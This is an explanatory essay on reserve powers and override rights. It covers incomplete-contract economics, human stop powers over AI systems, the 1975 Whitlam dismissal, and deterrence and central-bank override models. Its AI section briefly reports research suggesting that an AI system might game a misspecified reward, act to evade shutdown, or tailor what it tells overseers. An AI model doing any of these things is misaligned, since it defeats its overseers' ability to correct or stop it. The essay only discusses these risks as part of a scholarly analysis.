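# Reserve powers and override rights that go unused, and whether they lose their force

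## What reserve powers and override rights are

A reserve power is a power that a head of state may use without, or against, the advice of ministers. The usual example is the power to dismiss a prime minister. Most reserve powers are override rights, which are rights to reverse, suspend or stop what another person, body or machine is doing. Company owners have override rights over their managers. The people who build, run or regulate AI systems have, or want, a stop power, which is an override right to halt an AI system or withdraw it from users. These powers exist for emergencies, and their holders rarely use them. Whether disuse weakens them is a long-standing question in constitutional law that has recently arisen for AI as well.

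### The powers of a head of state

The Governor-General of New Zealand, who represents the King there, says the most important reserve power is to appoint a prime minister after an election or accept a sitting prime minister's resignation. The others are to dismiss a prime minister, force a dissolution of parliament and so an election, refuse a prime minister's request for an election, and refuse assent to legislation (the formal approval that turns a bill into law). No Governor-General has ever needed to use any of these powers except to appoint a prime minister after an election.

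British reserve powers have been used almost as rarely. In a House of Commons Library briefing, *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*, Torrance (2023) dates the last refusal of assent to 1708 and the last dismissal of a government to 1834, though some historians prefer 1783 for the dismissal. Elizabeth II last used personal discretion to choose a prime minister in 1963. Representatives of the Crown elsewhere have been bolder. The Governor General of Canada refused a dissolution in 1926, and the Governor-General of Australia dismissed a prime minister in 1975.

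Sources disagree about which powers are reserve powers. In a speech, *Our Constitutional Journey*, one New Zealand Governor-General counted four generally accepted reserve powers and left out refusing assent to a bill. NZHistory, the country's official history site, includes it, but only for a bill whose approval would be unlawful or would do irreparable harm to representative democracy. Blackburn (2023), in *The Formal Powers of the Royal Head of State*, objected to the term "reserve powers" and would call appointment, dissolution and assent "formal" or "ceremonial" powers. The lists may differ over refusing assent because it is the reserve power British monarchs have gone longest without using. Another possible reason is that a refusal sets an unelected person directly against an elected chamber.

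### Advice and convention

Formal ministerial advice, as Torrance explains, amounts to an instruction. The monarch acts on it, and the minister who gave it answers to Parliament for the result. The monarch may also seek informal advice, as George VI did in 1939 when he consulted a judge about refusing a dissolution, but the monarch need not follow it, and it does not shift responsibility to anyone else.

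No statute makes ministers' formal advice binding on the King or the Governor-General. As Keith (1990) sets out in *On the Constitution of New Zealand*, they are legally free to appoint and dismiss ministers, dissolve parliament, and assent to bills or not. They do these things only on the advice of ministers who have the support of the elected house because of a constitutional convention, a rule that officials treat as binding although courts do not enforce it. Since the duty is to follow ministers who have that support, it becomes uncertain when nobody can tell who has it, or when a government that has plainly lost it refuses to resign, and reserve powers are for situations like these.

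Legal text and practice differ mostly for historical reasons. English and Scottish kings once governed in person, and the law gave them the powers to do it. George I stopped attending Cabinet in 1714. After the Reform Acts of 1832, governments depended increasingly on popular support, and by the early twentieth century it was settled that monarchs used virtually all their powers on binding advice. These changes did not require anyone to repeal the old powers, and there was a practical reason to keep them. Keith notes that the New Zealand Cabinet has no legal power of its own. Its decisions take effect when the Governor-General or a minister signs a document.

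The legal power itself seldom falls into disuse. The King regularly assents to bills, but no monarch has refused one since 1708. Whether such a power has lapsed therefore depends on whether its holder still has discretion over how to use it, and statutes are a poor guide to that. Walter Bagehot complained in 1867 that the Queen had a hundred powers wavering between reality and desuetude (the loss of a legal rule's force through long disuse), and he wanted a good lawyer to write a book on which of them were "really usable". The British government surveyed 64 departments and agencies in 2007 and 2008 about the prerogative powers that ministers use, but it did not attempt an exhaustive list.

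### The right to decide what nobody foresaw

Economists arrived at a similar kind of authority by asking why one company would buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, began from the cost of writing contracts that cover everything. They divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and later wants more, but the contract doesn't mention a second run. The owner of the printing press decides whether to print them. A residual control right is the right to decide whatever a contract or instruction leaves unsettled, and Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding this right.

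*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract does not cover it. The mine's owner may supply high-ash coal and can charge a high price to switch to low-ash coal, because the plant has no good alternative. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refused. But a manager who needs the plant's permission to try a new idea, and may have to share the gains, has less reason to come up with one. The plant also cannot promise to interfere only when it would help, because residual rights concern matters that nobody could specify in advance. Drafters face the same difficulty when they try to write down when a head of state may dismiss a government.

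In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduce ownership of an asset to a single right, the right to exclude other people from using it. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer, expects a third of the gain, which is 80, and does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef expects half, which is 120, and learns it. Nobody puts the chef ashore in either case, but who has the right to do so affects whether the chef learns the cuisine.

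Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this theory by arguing that parties who can foresee what each outcome would be worth to them can, in principle, contract around events they cannot describe. According to an essay on the economics site VoxEU, their argument turned Hart's later research away from residual control rights. The objection is strongest for firms that know their payoffs and weaker for a constitution or a new AI system, where people can hardly put a value on outcomes they have not imagined.

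### Incomplete instructions to machines

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. They compare the reward function, the rule by which designers score a system's actions during training, to a contract. It is incomplete for much the same reasons as ordinary contracts are. Designers cannot think of every situation, thinking of more of them costs money, and nobody yet knows how to express some of what people value in a form that a machine can learn from. Sometimes designers leave gaps on purpose and plan to revise later. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such misspecification as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

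Courts, custom and the fear of a bad reputation fill gaps in human contracts, but not in reward functions. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases will knock it over. This argument dates from 2018 and concerns reinforcement learning. Language models trained on human writing have since absorbed much of this unwritten background, and most would avoid the vase. But their instructions are still incomplete in less familiar situations, which are the ones where people want an override.

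Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat property rights as one kind of control right, meaning any authority over actions in circumstances that no enforceable contract governs. Human authority to stop an AI system fits that description well. It matters when the system's stated objective doesn't cover a situation or has gone wrong, and it is close to Hart and Moore's bare right to exclude. But a coal mine's owner with full residual rights can order low-ash coal, while the holder of a stop power can decide only whether the system runs, not what should happen instead. Unlike a coal mine, an AI system also has an objective of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that developers can override a divergence between machine and human goals "in theory", but that the goals may conflict once training has begun, and that a sufficiently capable system might act to evade shutdown.

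### What makes a power usable

Much of the economic theory ignores that last problem. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticizes property-rights theorists for implicitly assuming that residual rights are perfectly enforced. Without that assumption, someone can hold a right without being able to count on it. A power is usable if it is legally valid, the holder can carry it out, and others will obey when the holder uses it. Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

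The British prorogation of 2019 was legally invalid, although the Queen was able to order it and Parliament obeyed. Boris Johnson advised her to prorogue Parliament (end its session) for five weeks. She made the order and Parliament stopped sitting, but in September the Supreme Court held that the advice had been unlawful and that the order based on it was null. This was not a reserve power, since the Queen acted on advice, but a court could find the same defect in the use of one.

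Ability is the subject of Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, who separate the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In their model a superior may always overrule a subordinate, but she needs information to do it sensibly. Let *p* be the probability that she learns enough to judge the options, *q* the probability that the subordinate does, and *B* her gain from the option that she would choose herself. When only the subordinate knows the options, she accepts his favourite, which is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B* to her. Her expected gain, before the cost of learning, is

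*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*.

A superior with too many matters to review approves almost everything a subordinate proposes, even though she still has the right to overrule him and he would comply. Aghion and Tirole give the example of the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept a thesis if they take no interest in it until it is finished.

Giving the superior more information has a drawback. If the subordinate gains *b* from his own favourite, each increase in *q* is worth (1 − *p*)*b* to him, so he has less reason to investigate when his superior is well informed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a parallel in AI, where a system's beliefs about what its overseers know may affect how much it tells them, including what they would need to know to use an off switch well.

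A power can fail solely because the people who must carry it out won't obey. In the coal mine example, the plant has bought the mine, its title is good, and it knows which coal it wants. But if nobody else can run the mine, the manager can refuse the order or demand a huge pay rise for following it, and the purchase, as Hart observes, was not worth much. Monarchs have been in a similar position. The constitutional scholar Ivor Jennings, whom Torrance quotes, held that a king could not in practice reject his ministers' advice unless he could find other ministers able to keep a majority in the Commons. William IV tried this in 1834, when he replaced Lord Melbourne with Sir Robert Peel. The example is imperfect because the dismissal took effect, but Peel could not command a majority in the Commons and Melbourne was back within months. Asquith, as prime minister, later reminded George V that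 the episode had lowered the Crown's authority.

### Who holds a stop power, and what disuse might do to it

Several parties may have the power to stop the same AI system. The operator, the business or agency that puts the system to work, can switch off its own use of it. The developer can withdraw a model from everyone if it runs only on machines the developer controls, but not once other people have downloaded copies. The developer's board can order its managers to withdraw the model. In Grossman and Hart's description of a corporation, shareholders hold this control as a group and delegate it to directors. A regulator may have legal authority to order a halt, as in the order that took two AI models offline in June 2026, but it normally depends on the company's engineers to carry the order out. An engineer with access to the servers can stop the system but may have no authority to do so.

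Disuse could damage any of the three conditions. Courts might come to treat a long-unused power as dead, which would end its validity. The holder might lose the knowledge, staff or equipment needed to carry it out. Ministers, employees or the public might come to think its use illegitimate, or rely so heavily on what it would stop that they refuse to comply. Disuse may also do no harm, because the power was preventing trouble without being used. From outside, years without use look the same in all these cases.

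## The Australian dismissal of 1975

On 11 November 1975 Sir John Kerr, the Governor-General of Australia, dismissed Gough Whitlam, a prime minister with a majority in the House of Representatives. No Governor-General had dismissed a prime minister against his will in the 74 years since the Australian federation began. Whitlam believed the power belonged to the distant past and that Kerr would not use it anyway. The crisis is unusually well documented, partly because Kerr wrote many letters about it.

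### Byng and Game

Two well-known precedents conflicted. In Canada in June 1926, the Liberal prime minister, Mackenzie King, held fewer seats than the Conservatives and faced a vote in the House of Commons over corruption in the customs department. He asked the Governor General, Lord Byng, for an election. Byng refused, King resigned, and Byng appointed the Conservative leader, Arthur Meighen. Meighen lost a vote in the House within days and asked for an election, which Byng granted. Byng had acted within his legal powers, but King campaigned against him for refusing one election and then granting another to his rival. King won in September and returned to office.

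The Australian precedent ended better for the Crown's representative. In 1932 Jack Lang, the Labor premier of New South Wales, refused to pay money that his state owed to the federal government. When this froze the state's bank accounts, he ordered that people pay the state only in cash. Unlike Kerr, the governor, Sir Philip Game, gave a clear warning first. He wrote to Lang that this was unlawful and that, if it went on, Game would have to find other ministers. Lang would not resign, so Game dismissed him and appointed the leader of the opposition as caretaker until an election, which Labor lost.

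### The deadlock over supply

Whitlam's Labor Party won elections in December 1972 and May 1974 but never controlled the Senate. *The dismissal* (Madden and Laing, 2025) recounts how state governments broke with convention in 1975 by filling two vacant Labor seats with people from outside the party. One of the appointees was on leave during the crisis because Labor was challenging his appointment in court. That left the opposition coalition, led by Malcolm Fraser of the Liberal Party, with an effective Senate majority of 30 to 29.

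On 16 October the Senate deferred the budget bills, which would provide supply, the money the government needed for salaries and ordinary services. The opposition would pass them only if Whitlam called an election for the House. Section 53 of the Constitution stops the Senate from originating or amending such bills, but not from rejecting them. Whitlam argued that a convention forbade rejection, although as leader of the opposition he had once promised to vote down a budget in both houses to destroy the government. To resolve deadlocks, section 57 allows the Governor-General to dissolve both houses, called a double dissolution, if the Senate rejects a bill twice with three months in between. But the supply bills were too recent to qualify, and the Treasurer told Kerr that the money would run out on 27 November.

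Whitlam refused to call an election for the House. In a letter of 20 November 1975 to the Queen's private secretary, Kerr wrote that Whitlam wanted to break the Senate's power over money bills forever and was ready to govern on bank credit into the new year. Some of the banks thought the scheme legally dubious. Whitlam rejected the compromises that Kerr proposed on 30 October and Fraser proposed on 2 November. The last practical date for an election before Christmas was 13 December, and an election on that date had to be called by 11 November.

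### Whether the power had survived

Section 64 of the Constitution gives the Governor-General the power to appoint and dismiss ministers. Everyone accepted the text, but they disagreed about whether Kerr could use the power on his own judgement or only on the prime minister's advice.

On 16 October Bob Ellicott, an opposition MP and former solicitor-general, published an opinion that Kerr had a duty to dismiss a government that could not say how it would obtain supply. Kerr asked the government for a reply, and on 6 November the attorney-general brought him a draft by Maurice Byers, the solicitor-general. The attorney-general had crossed out Byers's signature because he disagreed with the draft, which accepted that the reserve powers still existed.

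Scholars still disagree about what Byers concluded. Whitlam's biographer Jenny Hocking writes in her Pearls and Irritations essay *A calculated plot, an ambush, a coup* (2025) that he found "grave doubt" about whether powers unused in England for nearly 200 years still existed. The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey argues instead, in her *Sir Maurice Byers Lecture 2020*, published in Bar News, that Byers accepted that Kerr could dismiss a government and denied only that he had to. Kerr's letter of 20 November suggests that each of them is partly right. According to Kerr, Byers conceded the reserve power in general but doubted that it still covered the use Kerr wanted to make of it, a "forced dissolution", in which the Crown brings about an election against its ministers' wishes. Byers doubted this because the power had so rarely been exercised.

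Twomey also argues that Byers looked for precedents in the wrong places. He relied on books from the 1930s and 1940s about Britain and Canada, and missed events in the state of Victoria within living memory. Victorian politicians had blocked supply at least nine times to force an election. In 1945 the premier, Albert Dunstan, could not get supply and wanted an election anyway. The governor refused to be a party to illegal spending and required Dunstan to resign. A caretaker government then passed supply and called an election. The public heard only that Dunstan had resigned. Since governors keep such dealings confidential for decades, lawyers can think a power has lapsed even though its holders have recently used it.

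Fraser gave Kerr a different reason to act. In their last talk before the dismissal, he told Kerr that the reserve power would be destroyed forever if Kerr did not use it now, and that he would have to say so publicly. Kerr heard "an element of threat" in this. Whitlam also hoped to set a precedent, since a Senate that gave in would find it hard to block supply again. Both leaders therefore expected the outcome to decide which powers would remain usable.

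### The race to the Palace

A Governor-General can dismiss a prime minister, who can in turn advise the monarch to end the Governor-General's appointment. Whitlam joked about this before a dinner on 16 October 1975, telling Kerr that it might come down to which of them reached the Queen first. "We all laughed," Kerr reported the next day, in a letter excerpted in the Bay Post's *Quotes from the Palace Letters*. But Kerr did not think it was only a joke, and he had already raised the danger with Prince Charles in September. The Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, had answered in a letter of 2 October that the Queen would take such a request "most unkindly" but would in the end have to follow her prime minister's advice.

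Kerr had a reason not to warn Whitlam, who could respond by calling an election or by asking the Queen to remove Kerr. If Whitlam went to the Queen, Kerr might lose the power before he had used it, and a successor who knew little of the crisis would face the same prime minister. If Kerr gave no warning, he could dismiss Whitlam by handing him a letter, and Whitlam would immediately lose his right to advise the Queen. So even a Governor-General who much preferred a voluntary election did better to hide his intention. But because Whitlam saw no danger, he had no reason to give way, and the power could not influence him until Kerr used it.

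Kerr actively concealed his thinking from Whitlam. Whitlam's speechwriter, Graham Freudenberg, records that Kerr telephoned Whitlam about Ellicott's opinion and asked, "It's all bullshit, isn't it?" After his meetings with Kerr, Whitlam told Labor members not to worry. He did allow for the possibility of dismissal once, remarking that the only way to get a House election would be for Kerr "to do a Sir Philip Game". Kerr took this to mean that Whitlam thought him too weak to do it and was warning him of the hatred that would follow.

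Whitlam probably could not have removed Kerr within 24 hours of a warning. That month Whitlam had asked the Palace to revoke the standby commission under which the governor of Queensland could act in Kerr's place, and the process took ten days. The journalists Paul Kelly and Troy Bramston think that removing Kerr would also have required written notice. Kerr had considered that his removal might be delayed in this way, and wrote that he would then have been "impotent" or facing "much more serious decisions". He would still have had the legal power to dismiss Whitlam, but using it while the Queen considered a request for his own removal would have drawn her into the dispute.

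Game had been safer from removal when he warned Lang, because British ministers, not the premier, advised the King on the appointment of state governors. Even so, a premier of New South Wales had managed to have a governor replaced in 1916, after the governor objected to a plan to extend the parliament's term.

Whitlam had also shown Kerr how to dismiss someone without notice. Earlier in 1975, Whitlam had Kerr dismiss two ministers, Clyde Cameron and Jim Cairns, both of whom asked for a hearing. Whitlam advised Kerr that he could dismiss them at once without hearing them, and that the courts could not review the decision. Five months later, Kerr used the same section of the Constitution to dismiss Whitlam, and Twomey argues that Whitlam's advice prepared the way. When Kerr dismissed Cameron and Cairns, however, he was acting on a prime minister's advice.

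### The afternoon of 11 November

Whitlam and Fraser met at 9 a.m. and reached no agreement. Whitlam then arranged to see Kerr to advise an election for half the Senate. He arrived just before 1 p.m., while Fraser waited in another room. Kerr asked whether Whitlam meant to govern without supply, and by Kerr's account he said yes. Kerr gave him a letter ending his appointment, with a statement of reasons attached. Kerr then appointed Fraser as caretaker prime minister, on condition that he secure supply, advise an election for both houses and start no new policies.

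Labor senators helped Fraser meet the first condition because nobody had told them about the dismissal in time, and they moved to pass the budget bills as planned. The opposition let the bills through, and the Senate passed them at 2.24 p.m. Ten minutes later Fraser told the House that he was prime minister. The House voted no confidence in him by 64 to 54 and asked its Speaker, Gordon Scholes, to advise Kerr to reappoint Whitlam. Kerr's office gave Scholes an appointment for 4.45 p.m.

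By then Kerr had approved the budget bills and, on Fraser's advice, dissolved both houses. Because the budget bills could not be grounds for a double dissolution, he relied on 21 other bills, all Labor measures that Fraser's own side had twice rejected in the Senate. Kerr's official secretary was reading the proclamation dissolving Parliament to a booing crowd while Scholes met Kerr. The next day Scholes (1975) wrote to the Queen, asking her to restore Whitlam. Charteris replied that under the Australian Constitution only the Governor-General could appoint a prime minister.

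Like Peel in 1834, Fraser could not command the lower house, but he controlled the Senate, which could pass the budget bills, and he needed to last only a few hours until the House was dissolved. Kerr still depended on other people's cooperation. Officials treated his documents as valid, the Senate passed the bills, and Whitlam, though furious, began campaigning at once. Whitlam later said it would have been wiser for Scholes to take the budget bills to Kerr himself than to let them go ahead of him. If Labor's leaders had told their senators about the dismissal an hour earlier, Fraser might have found it much harder to get the bills passed.

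At the election on 13 December, the Coalition won 91 of the 127 House seats to Labor's 36, and a Senate majority with 35 seats to Labor's 27. Many voters were angry about the dismissal, but the Coalition campaigned on the economy. Its victory does not necessarily show that voters approved of Kerr's action.

### Kerr's reasons and the objections

Kerr published his reasons the same day in a statement held by the National Archives of Australia. He argued that the Senate has the power to refuse supply, and that a prime minister who cannot obtain it must resign or advise a general election. If the prime minister does neither, Kerr wrote, the Governor-General has the authority and the duty to dismiss him. Kerr answered the claim that a convention restrained the Senate by saying that "the Constitution must prevail over any convention". He thought the section 57 procedure was too slow for a supply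 crisis, a half-Senate election was too uncertain, and bank credit was no substitute for supply.

Sir Garfield Barwick, the Chief Justice, had made the central comparison, with Britain, in a letter of advice dated 10 November 1975. In Britain, a prime minister must keep the confidence of the House of Commons, which alone controls supply. In Australia, supply needs the approval of two elected houses, so Barwick reasoned that failing to get supply through the Senate has the same consequence as losing the confidence of the Commons in Britain. His critics object that this makes a government answerable to a chamber that does not choose it, and lets a hostile Senate force the House to an election whenever a budget comes up. Kerr's remark about conventions does not settle the matter either, because the Governor-General's duty to follow ministers' advice is itself a convention. As Steketee (2020)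 points out in *I think you are playing the 'Vice-Regal' hand with skill and wisdom*, the Governor-General is the constitutional head of the armed forces, but nobody thinks he may call out the troops on his own judgement.

The timing is harder to defend than the legal argument. Kerr acted 16 days before the money was due to run out. The opposition had a Senate majority of one and needed every vote, and Kelly names four Coalition senators who later said they would have changed sides. Kerr may have had doubts. By some accounts, he asked Fraser's new ministers on 12 November to confirm that the Senate would never have given in. Sir William Heseltine, then one of the Queen's assistant private secretaries, said in an interview published by the Australian Monarchist League that Palace staff thought Kerr had moved "too precipitously" in a crisis they considered political rather than constitutional.

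Kerr could not have known in November what senators would say years later, and the Senate had just refused supply for the third time. Waiting past 11 November would also have ruled out an election before Christmas. Twomey describes a prolonged supply dispute in Victoria in the 1870s, when the government dismissed judges and public servants it could not pay, courts closed, and depositors ran on the banks. Britain demoted the governor, Sir George Bowen, for going along with his ministers, and had earlier recalled his predecessor, Sir Charles Darling, for similar conduct. On balance the evidence suggests that a settlement was quite possible in 1975, but not that Kerr could have counted on one.

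Many people who accept that Kerr had the power still condemn his secrecy. Kelly blames Fraser for starting the crisis and Whitlam for exploiting it, but blames Kerr most, for never giving a final warning. Kerr's predecessor, Sir Paul Hasluck, thought a Governor-General should counsel, advise and warn. Even Sir Anthony Mason, a High Court judge who secretly advised Kerr for months and drafted a letter of dismissal for him, said he had told Kerr to warn Whitlam as a matter of fairness. Mason's part became public only in 2012.

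Critics also objected to Kerr's consulting judges. Whitlam had told Kerr not to consult Barwick, who had been a minister in a Liberal government and had repeatedly sided against Labor's laws in court. Barwick assumed in his letter that the dispute was unlikely to reach his court, but his private advice made it hard for him to judge the matter if it did. He also referred to "a course on which you had determined", so his advice confirmed a decision Kerr had already made. Kerr's defenders can cite a Victorian governor who consulted two chief justices in 1952.

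That 1952 case also offered a way to end the crisis without keeping Fraser in office. The governor replaced a premier who could not get supply, and the new premier obtained it but lost the confidence of the lower house. The governor then reinstated the old premier on condition that he hold an immediate election. Kerr could have done the same on the afternoon of 11 November, but apparently nobody told him about the precedent. Whitlam suggested something similar to Charteris by telephone that day, but wanted to choose the election date himself. Byers advised Kerr that he could go ahead with the dissolution. Twomey agrees that it broke no convention, because a prime minister who loses the confidence of the House must either resign or obtain an election, and Fraser had obtained one.

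### What the Palace letters showed

The National Archives of Australia's *Kerr Palace Letters* counts 212 letters exchanged between Kerr and the Palace from August 1974 to December 1977. The Archives treated them as private papers under the Queen's control until Hocking sued. In May 2020 the High Court ruled six to one that they were government records, and the Archives released them on 14 July.

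The letters confirmed that Kerr did not tell the Queen beforehand. On 11 November he wrote to Charteris that "it was better for Her Majesty not to know in advance".

The letters also showed that Kerr had been discussing a possible dismissal with the Palace since July without telling Whitlam. In a letter of 4 November that Steketee quotes, Charteris wrote that he believed the reserve powers still existed, although people often argue that powers unused for many years do not. Their existence, he wrote, "affects the situation and the way people think and act". He added that Kerr should use them only when there was demonstrably no other course. After the dismissal, in a letter of 17 November, Charteris praised Kerr for keeping the Queen uninformed.

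Hocking considers this correspondence improper. She says Kerr set aside the advice of Australia's solicitor-general in favour of advice from the Queen's private secretary, who should not have given any. Heseltine replies that Kerr never asked the Queen what to do and that she never told him. The journalist David Solomon takes a position between them in *The Palace Letters show that the Palace effectively encouraged John Kerr*. He thinks the letters strengthened Kerr's resolve and led him to give no warning, but did not persuade him that he had the power, because he was already sure of it.

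Twomey uses the letters mainly to trace the legal advice that Kerr received in Australia. In them, for example, Kerr reports Whitlam's advice on dismissing Cameron without a hearing, and Charteris agrees that Kerr was right to follow it. Her account gives more weight to Whitlam's advice, and to Kerr's distrust of the government's lawyers, than to encouragement from London. This fits Kerr's confidence about the law better than Hocking's account does. But Charteris told Kerr in his letter of 2 October that the Queen could not protect him, which made secrecy more attractive whether or not Charteris intended it.

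The dispute continued at the fiftieth anniversary in November 2025. The Labor prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the dismissal "a calculated plot". Hocking welcomed his remark, and she and Matt Harvey now describe a "double dismissal", first of the government and then of a House that had voted against Fraser. The Liberal politician Leeser (2025), in *50th Anniversary of the Dismissal*, called the dismissal the constitutional resolution of Australia's most acute political crisis.

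### Whether use strengthened the power

Kerr thought he had strengthened the reserve power by using it. *Letter, James to Bevan* (1975), a report by the British High Commissioner in Canberra, records a conversation on 11 December in which Kerr said it was no bad thing for the public to learn that the Crown had reserve powers, and that such a reminder might be needed only every 25 or 50 years. Six days later Whitlam told the High Commissioner that the whole Labor movement had been shocked to find that these powers could be "resuscitated". As prime minister, Whitlam had denied that the power existed. He now wanted to abolish it, which suggests that he had come to believe it existed.

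No Governor-General has dismissed a prime minister since 1975, and no Senate has forced a government out by blocking supply. A power may deter people if they believe in it, but this does not prove that it has. Prime ministers may have become more careful, or oppositions may have decided that blocking supply was too destructive. Nobody can distinguish between these explanations unless another government tries to carry on after losing supply.

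The harm to Kerr is much easier to document. Whitlam told the High Commissioner that crowds would boo Kerr, and that Labor members might boycott his speeches and decline his invitations. Much of this happened, and Labor members of parliament who had been his friends broke with him. Kerr resigned in 1977. Fraser tried to make him ambassador to UNESCO but withdrew the nomination after a public outcry, and Kerr spent several years in Europe. He died in 1991, and his family buried him before the public learned of his death. That year, Whitlam said no future Governor-General was likely to act as Kerr had, for fear of "contempt and isolation".

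Whitlam was not a neutral witness, since he and his party had organized much of Kerr's isolation. But that makes his prediction more plausible, because a future Governor-General would expect the same treatment from the party he dismissed. Kerr suffered most of the consequences, while Fraser gained seven years in office and, according to Freudenberg, his side scarcely defended Kerr. Kerr never conceded that he had been wrong. He later told Canada's Governor General, Jules Léger, that he had served the monarchy well, according to notes that Hocking describes in *Whitlam dismissal secrets unearthed from the archives of the Canadian governor-general*.

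The dismissal made it difficult to argue that the power had lapsed, and Byers confirmed in 1983 that Kerr had possessed it, but the dismissal also gave later holders a strong personal reason not to use the power. The evidence for that reluctance is better than the evidence for deterrence, although it comes from what people have said rather than from a second crisis. In 2025 the current Governor-General, Sam Mostyn, said of Kerr's conduct, "I would not act in that way," though she was rejecting only dismissal without warning.

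Australians changed the Constitution only slightly. A 1977 referendum required that a replacement senator come from the same party as the senator who left. If that rule had applied in 1975, a Labor senator would have sat in the absent member's place and the Senate would have been split 30 to 30. A tied vote fails in the Senate, so the opposition could not have deferred the budget, though it could still have defeated it outright. The Senate kept its power to refuse supply, and the Governor-General kept the power to dismiss. The prime minister can still advise the monarch to remove the Governor-General, so a Governor-General who followed Mostyn's rule and gave a warning would also give the prime minister time to act first.

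## How a power can work without being used

If Australian prime ministers since 1975 have held back because they remembered Whitlam's dismissal, the power to dismiss them has worked for fifty years without anyone using it. A simple model shows how this is possible and when long disuse should make people doubt a power.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a minister or a company is thinking of overstepping a limit. Overstepping brings a gain *g* if nobody intervenes, and a loss *L* if the holder of an override right steps in. Let *p* be the chance that the holder steps in. The expected result of overstepping is

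(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*,

which is negative when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). If *g* is 1 and *L* is 4, the threshold is 0.2. Someone who puts the chance of intervention at 0.25 will hold back, even though the holder would do nothing three times out of four.

Here *p* is the chance that the holder would act if someone overstepped, not how often the holder acts. Whether *p* is 0.25 or 0.9, everyone facing these stakes holds back, so the holder never has to act. A power that works perfectly is therefore never used, and each use means that deterrence failed. A record of no uses is consistent with any *p* above the threshold, and also with a *p* of zero if nobody wanted to overstep.

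The threshold depends on the stakes. A prime minister has a lot to lose by being dismissed, so even a small chance of it may be enough to deter them. But if an override only reverses a decision and imposes no further loss on the other side, *L* is zero and the threshold is 1, so anything with some chance of getting through is worth trying. People also differ in how much they stand to gain. If *L* is still 4 but *g* is also 4, the threshold is 0.5, and someone in that position will overstep when *p* is 0.25. A power that deters nearly everyone can therefore still be used occasionally, against those with the most to gain from overstepping.

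An intervention succeeds only if the holder is willing to act and the power is valid, within the holder's ability to use, and obeyed. If each of these four conditions has an independent 0.7 chance of being met, *p* is about 0.24, slightly above the 0.2 needed for deterrence. If the chance for any one of them drops to 0.5, *p* falls to about 0.17 and deterrence fails, even though each condition is still at least as likely as not to be met.

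Deterrence depends on what the person who might overstep believes about *p*, which is why Kerr's hidden willingness to act did not restrain Whitlam.

### Anticipated reactions

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, described this kind of influence in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. Officials shape their proposals around what they expect a parliament or a superior to accept. This gives the parliament influence over them but leaves no vetoes or quarrels for a historian to find. Charteris applied the same idea when he told Kerr that the existence of the reserve powers affected how people thought and acted.

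The rule can explain any case in which a power goes unused. A minister may drop a plan for fear of an override, but also because of a shortage of money or a change of mind. Evidence for the rule therefore has to come from outside the record of use. It could come from people who held back and explain why, or from a similar place that lacks the power and has different outcomes.

The rule also applies only to someone who can look ahead. A company deciding whether to release an AI model can anticipate a regulator's order to withdraw it. But a power to stop a system when its software fails can't deter the fault, so it has to work when someone uses it.

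### A central bank that the government can override

Economists have applied a precise version of Friedrich's rule to central banks. A government that controls monetary policy is tempted to let inflation rise to increase output and employment. Workers and firms expect the inflation and build it into wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker does too little to protect output when a serious shock hits.

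Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper, *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, proposed that the government keep a right to override the central banker but make it costly to use. The government first appoints the banker and fixes the cost of an override, *c*. Next, workers and firms agree on wages. Then a shock arrives, the banker chooses an inflation rate, and the government either accepts that rate or pays *c* and sets its own.

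A simplified version shows what happens next. Let *x* be the inflation rate that would bring output to the level the government wants. The government's loss from an inflation rate *π* is

(*π* − *x*)² + *aπ*²,

where *a* is the weight it puts on keeping inflation low. The banker's loss has the same form with a larger weight, *b*. The government's favourite rate is then *x*/(1 + *a*) and the banker's is *x*/(1 + *b*), which is lower. A rate that is *d* points away from the government's favourite costs it an extra (1 + *a*)*d*², so it will override only when that amount is more than *c*.

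With the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2, the government will tolerate any rate within one point of the one it prefers.

| *x* | Government's favourite rate | Banker's favourite rate | Rate the banker sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 18 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

When *x* is 3 or 6, the banker gets their preferred rate. When *x* is 12, a banker who insisted on 4 would cause the government a loss of 8, so the government would accept a loss of 2 to override the banker and set the rate at 6. The banker prefers 5 to 6, and so sets 5. The government accepts this because it would now gain no more from an override than it would lose by using one. The same reasoning holds for a shock of any size. The banker can always find a rate that the government will accept and that the banker prefers to the result of an override, so the override never happens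 in equilibrium.

The override right changes policy even when it is unused. Without it, inflation would be 4 instead of 5 when *x* is 12, and 6 instead of 8 when *x* is 18. An observer who looked only for overrides would conclude that the right did nothing. Comparing the banker's conduct in ordinary times and in severe shocks might reveal the effect, but the observer could not easily rule out that the banker had simply wanted a higher rate.

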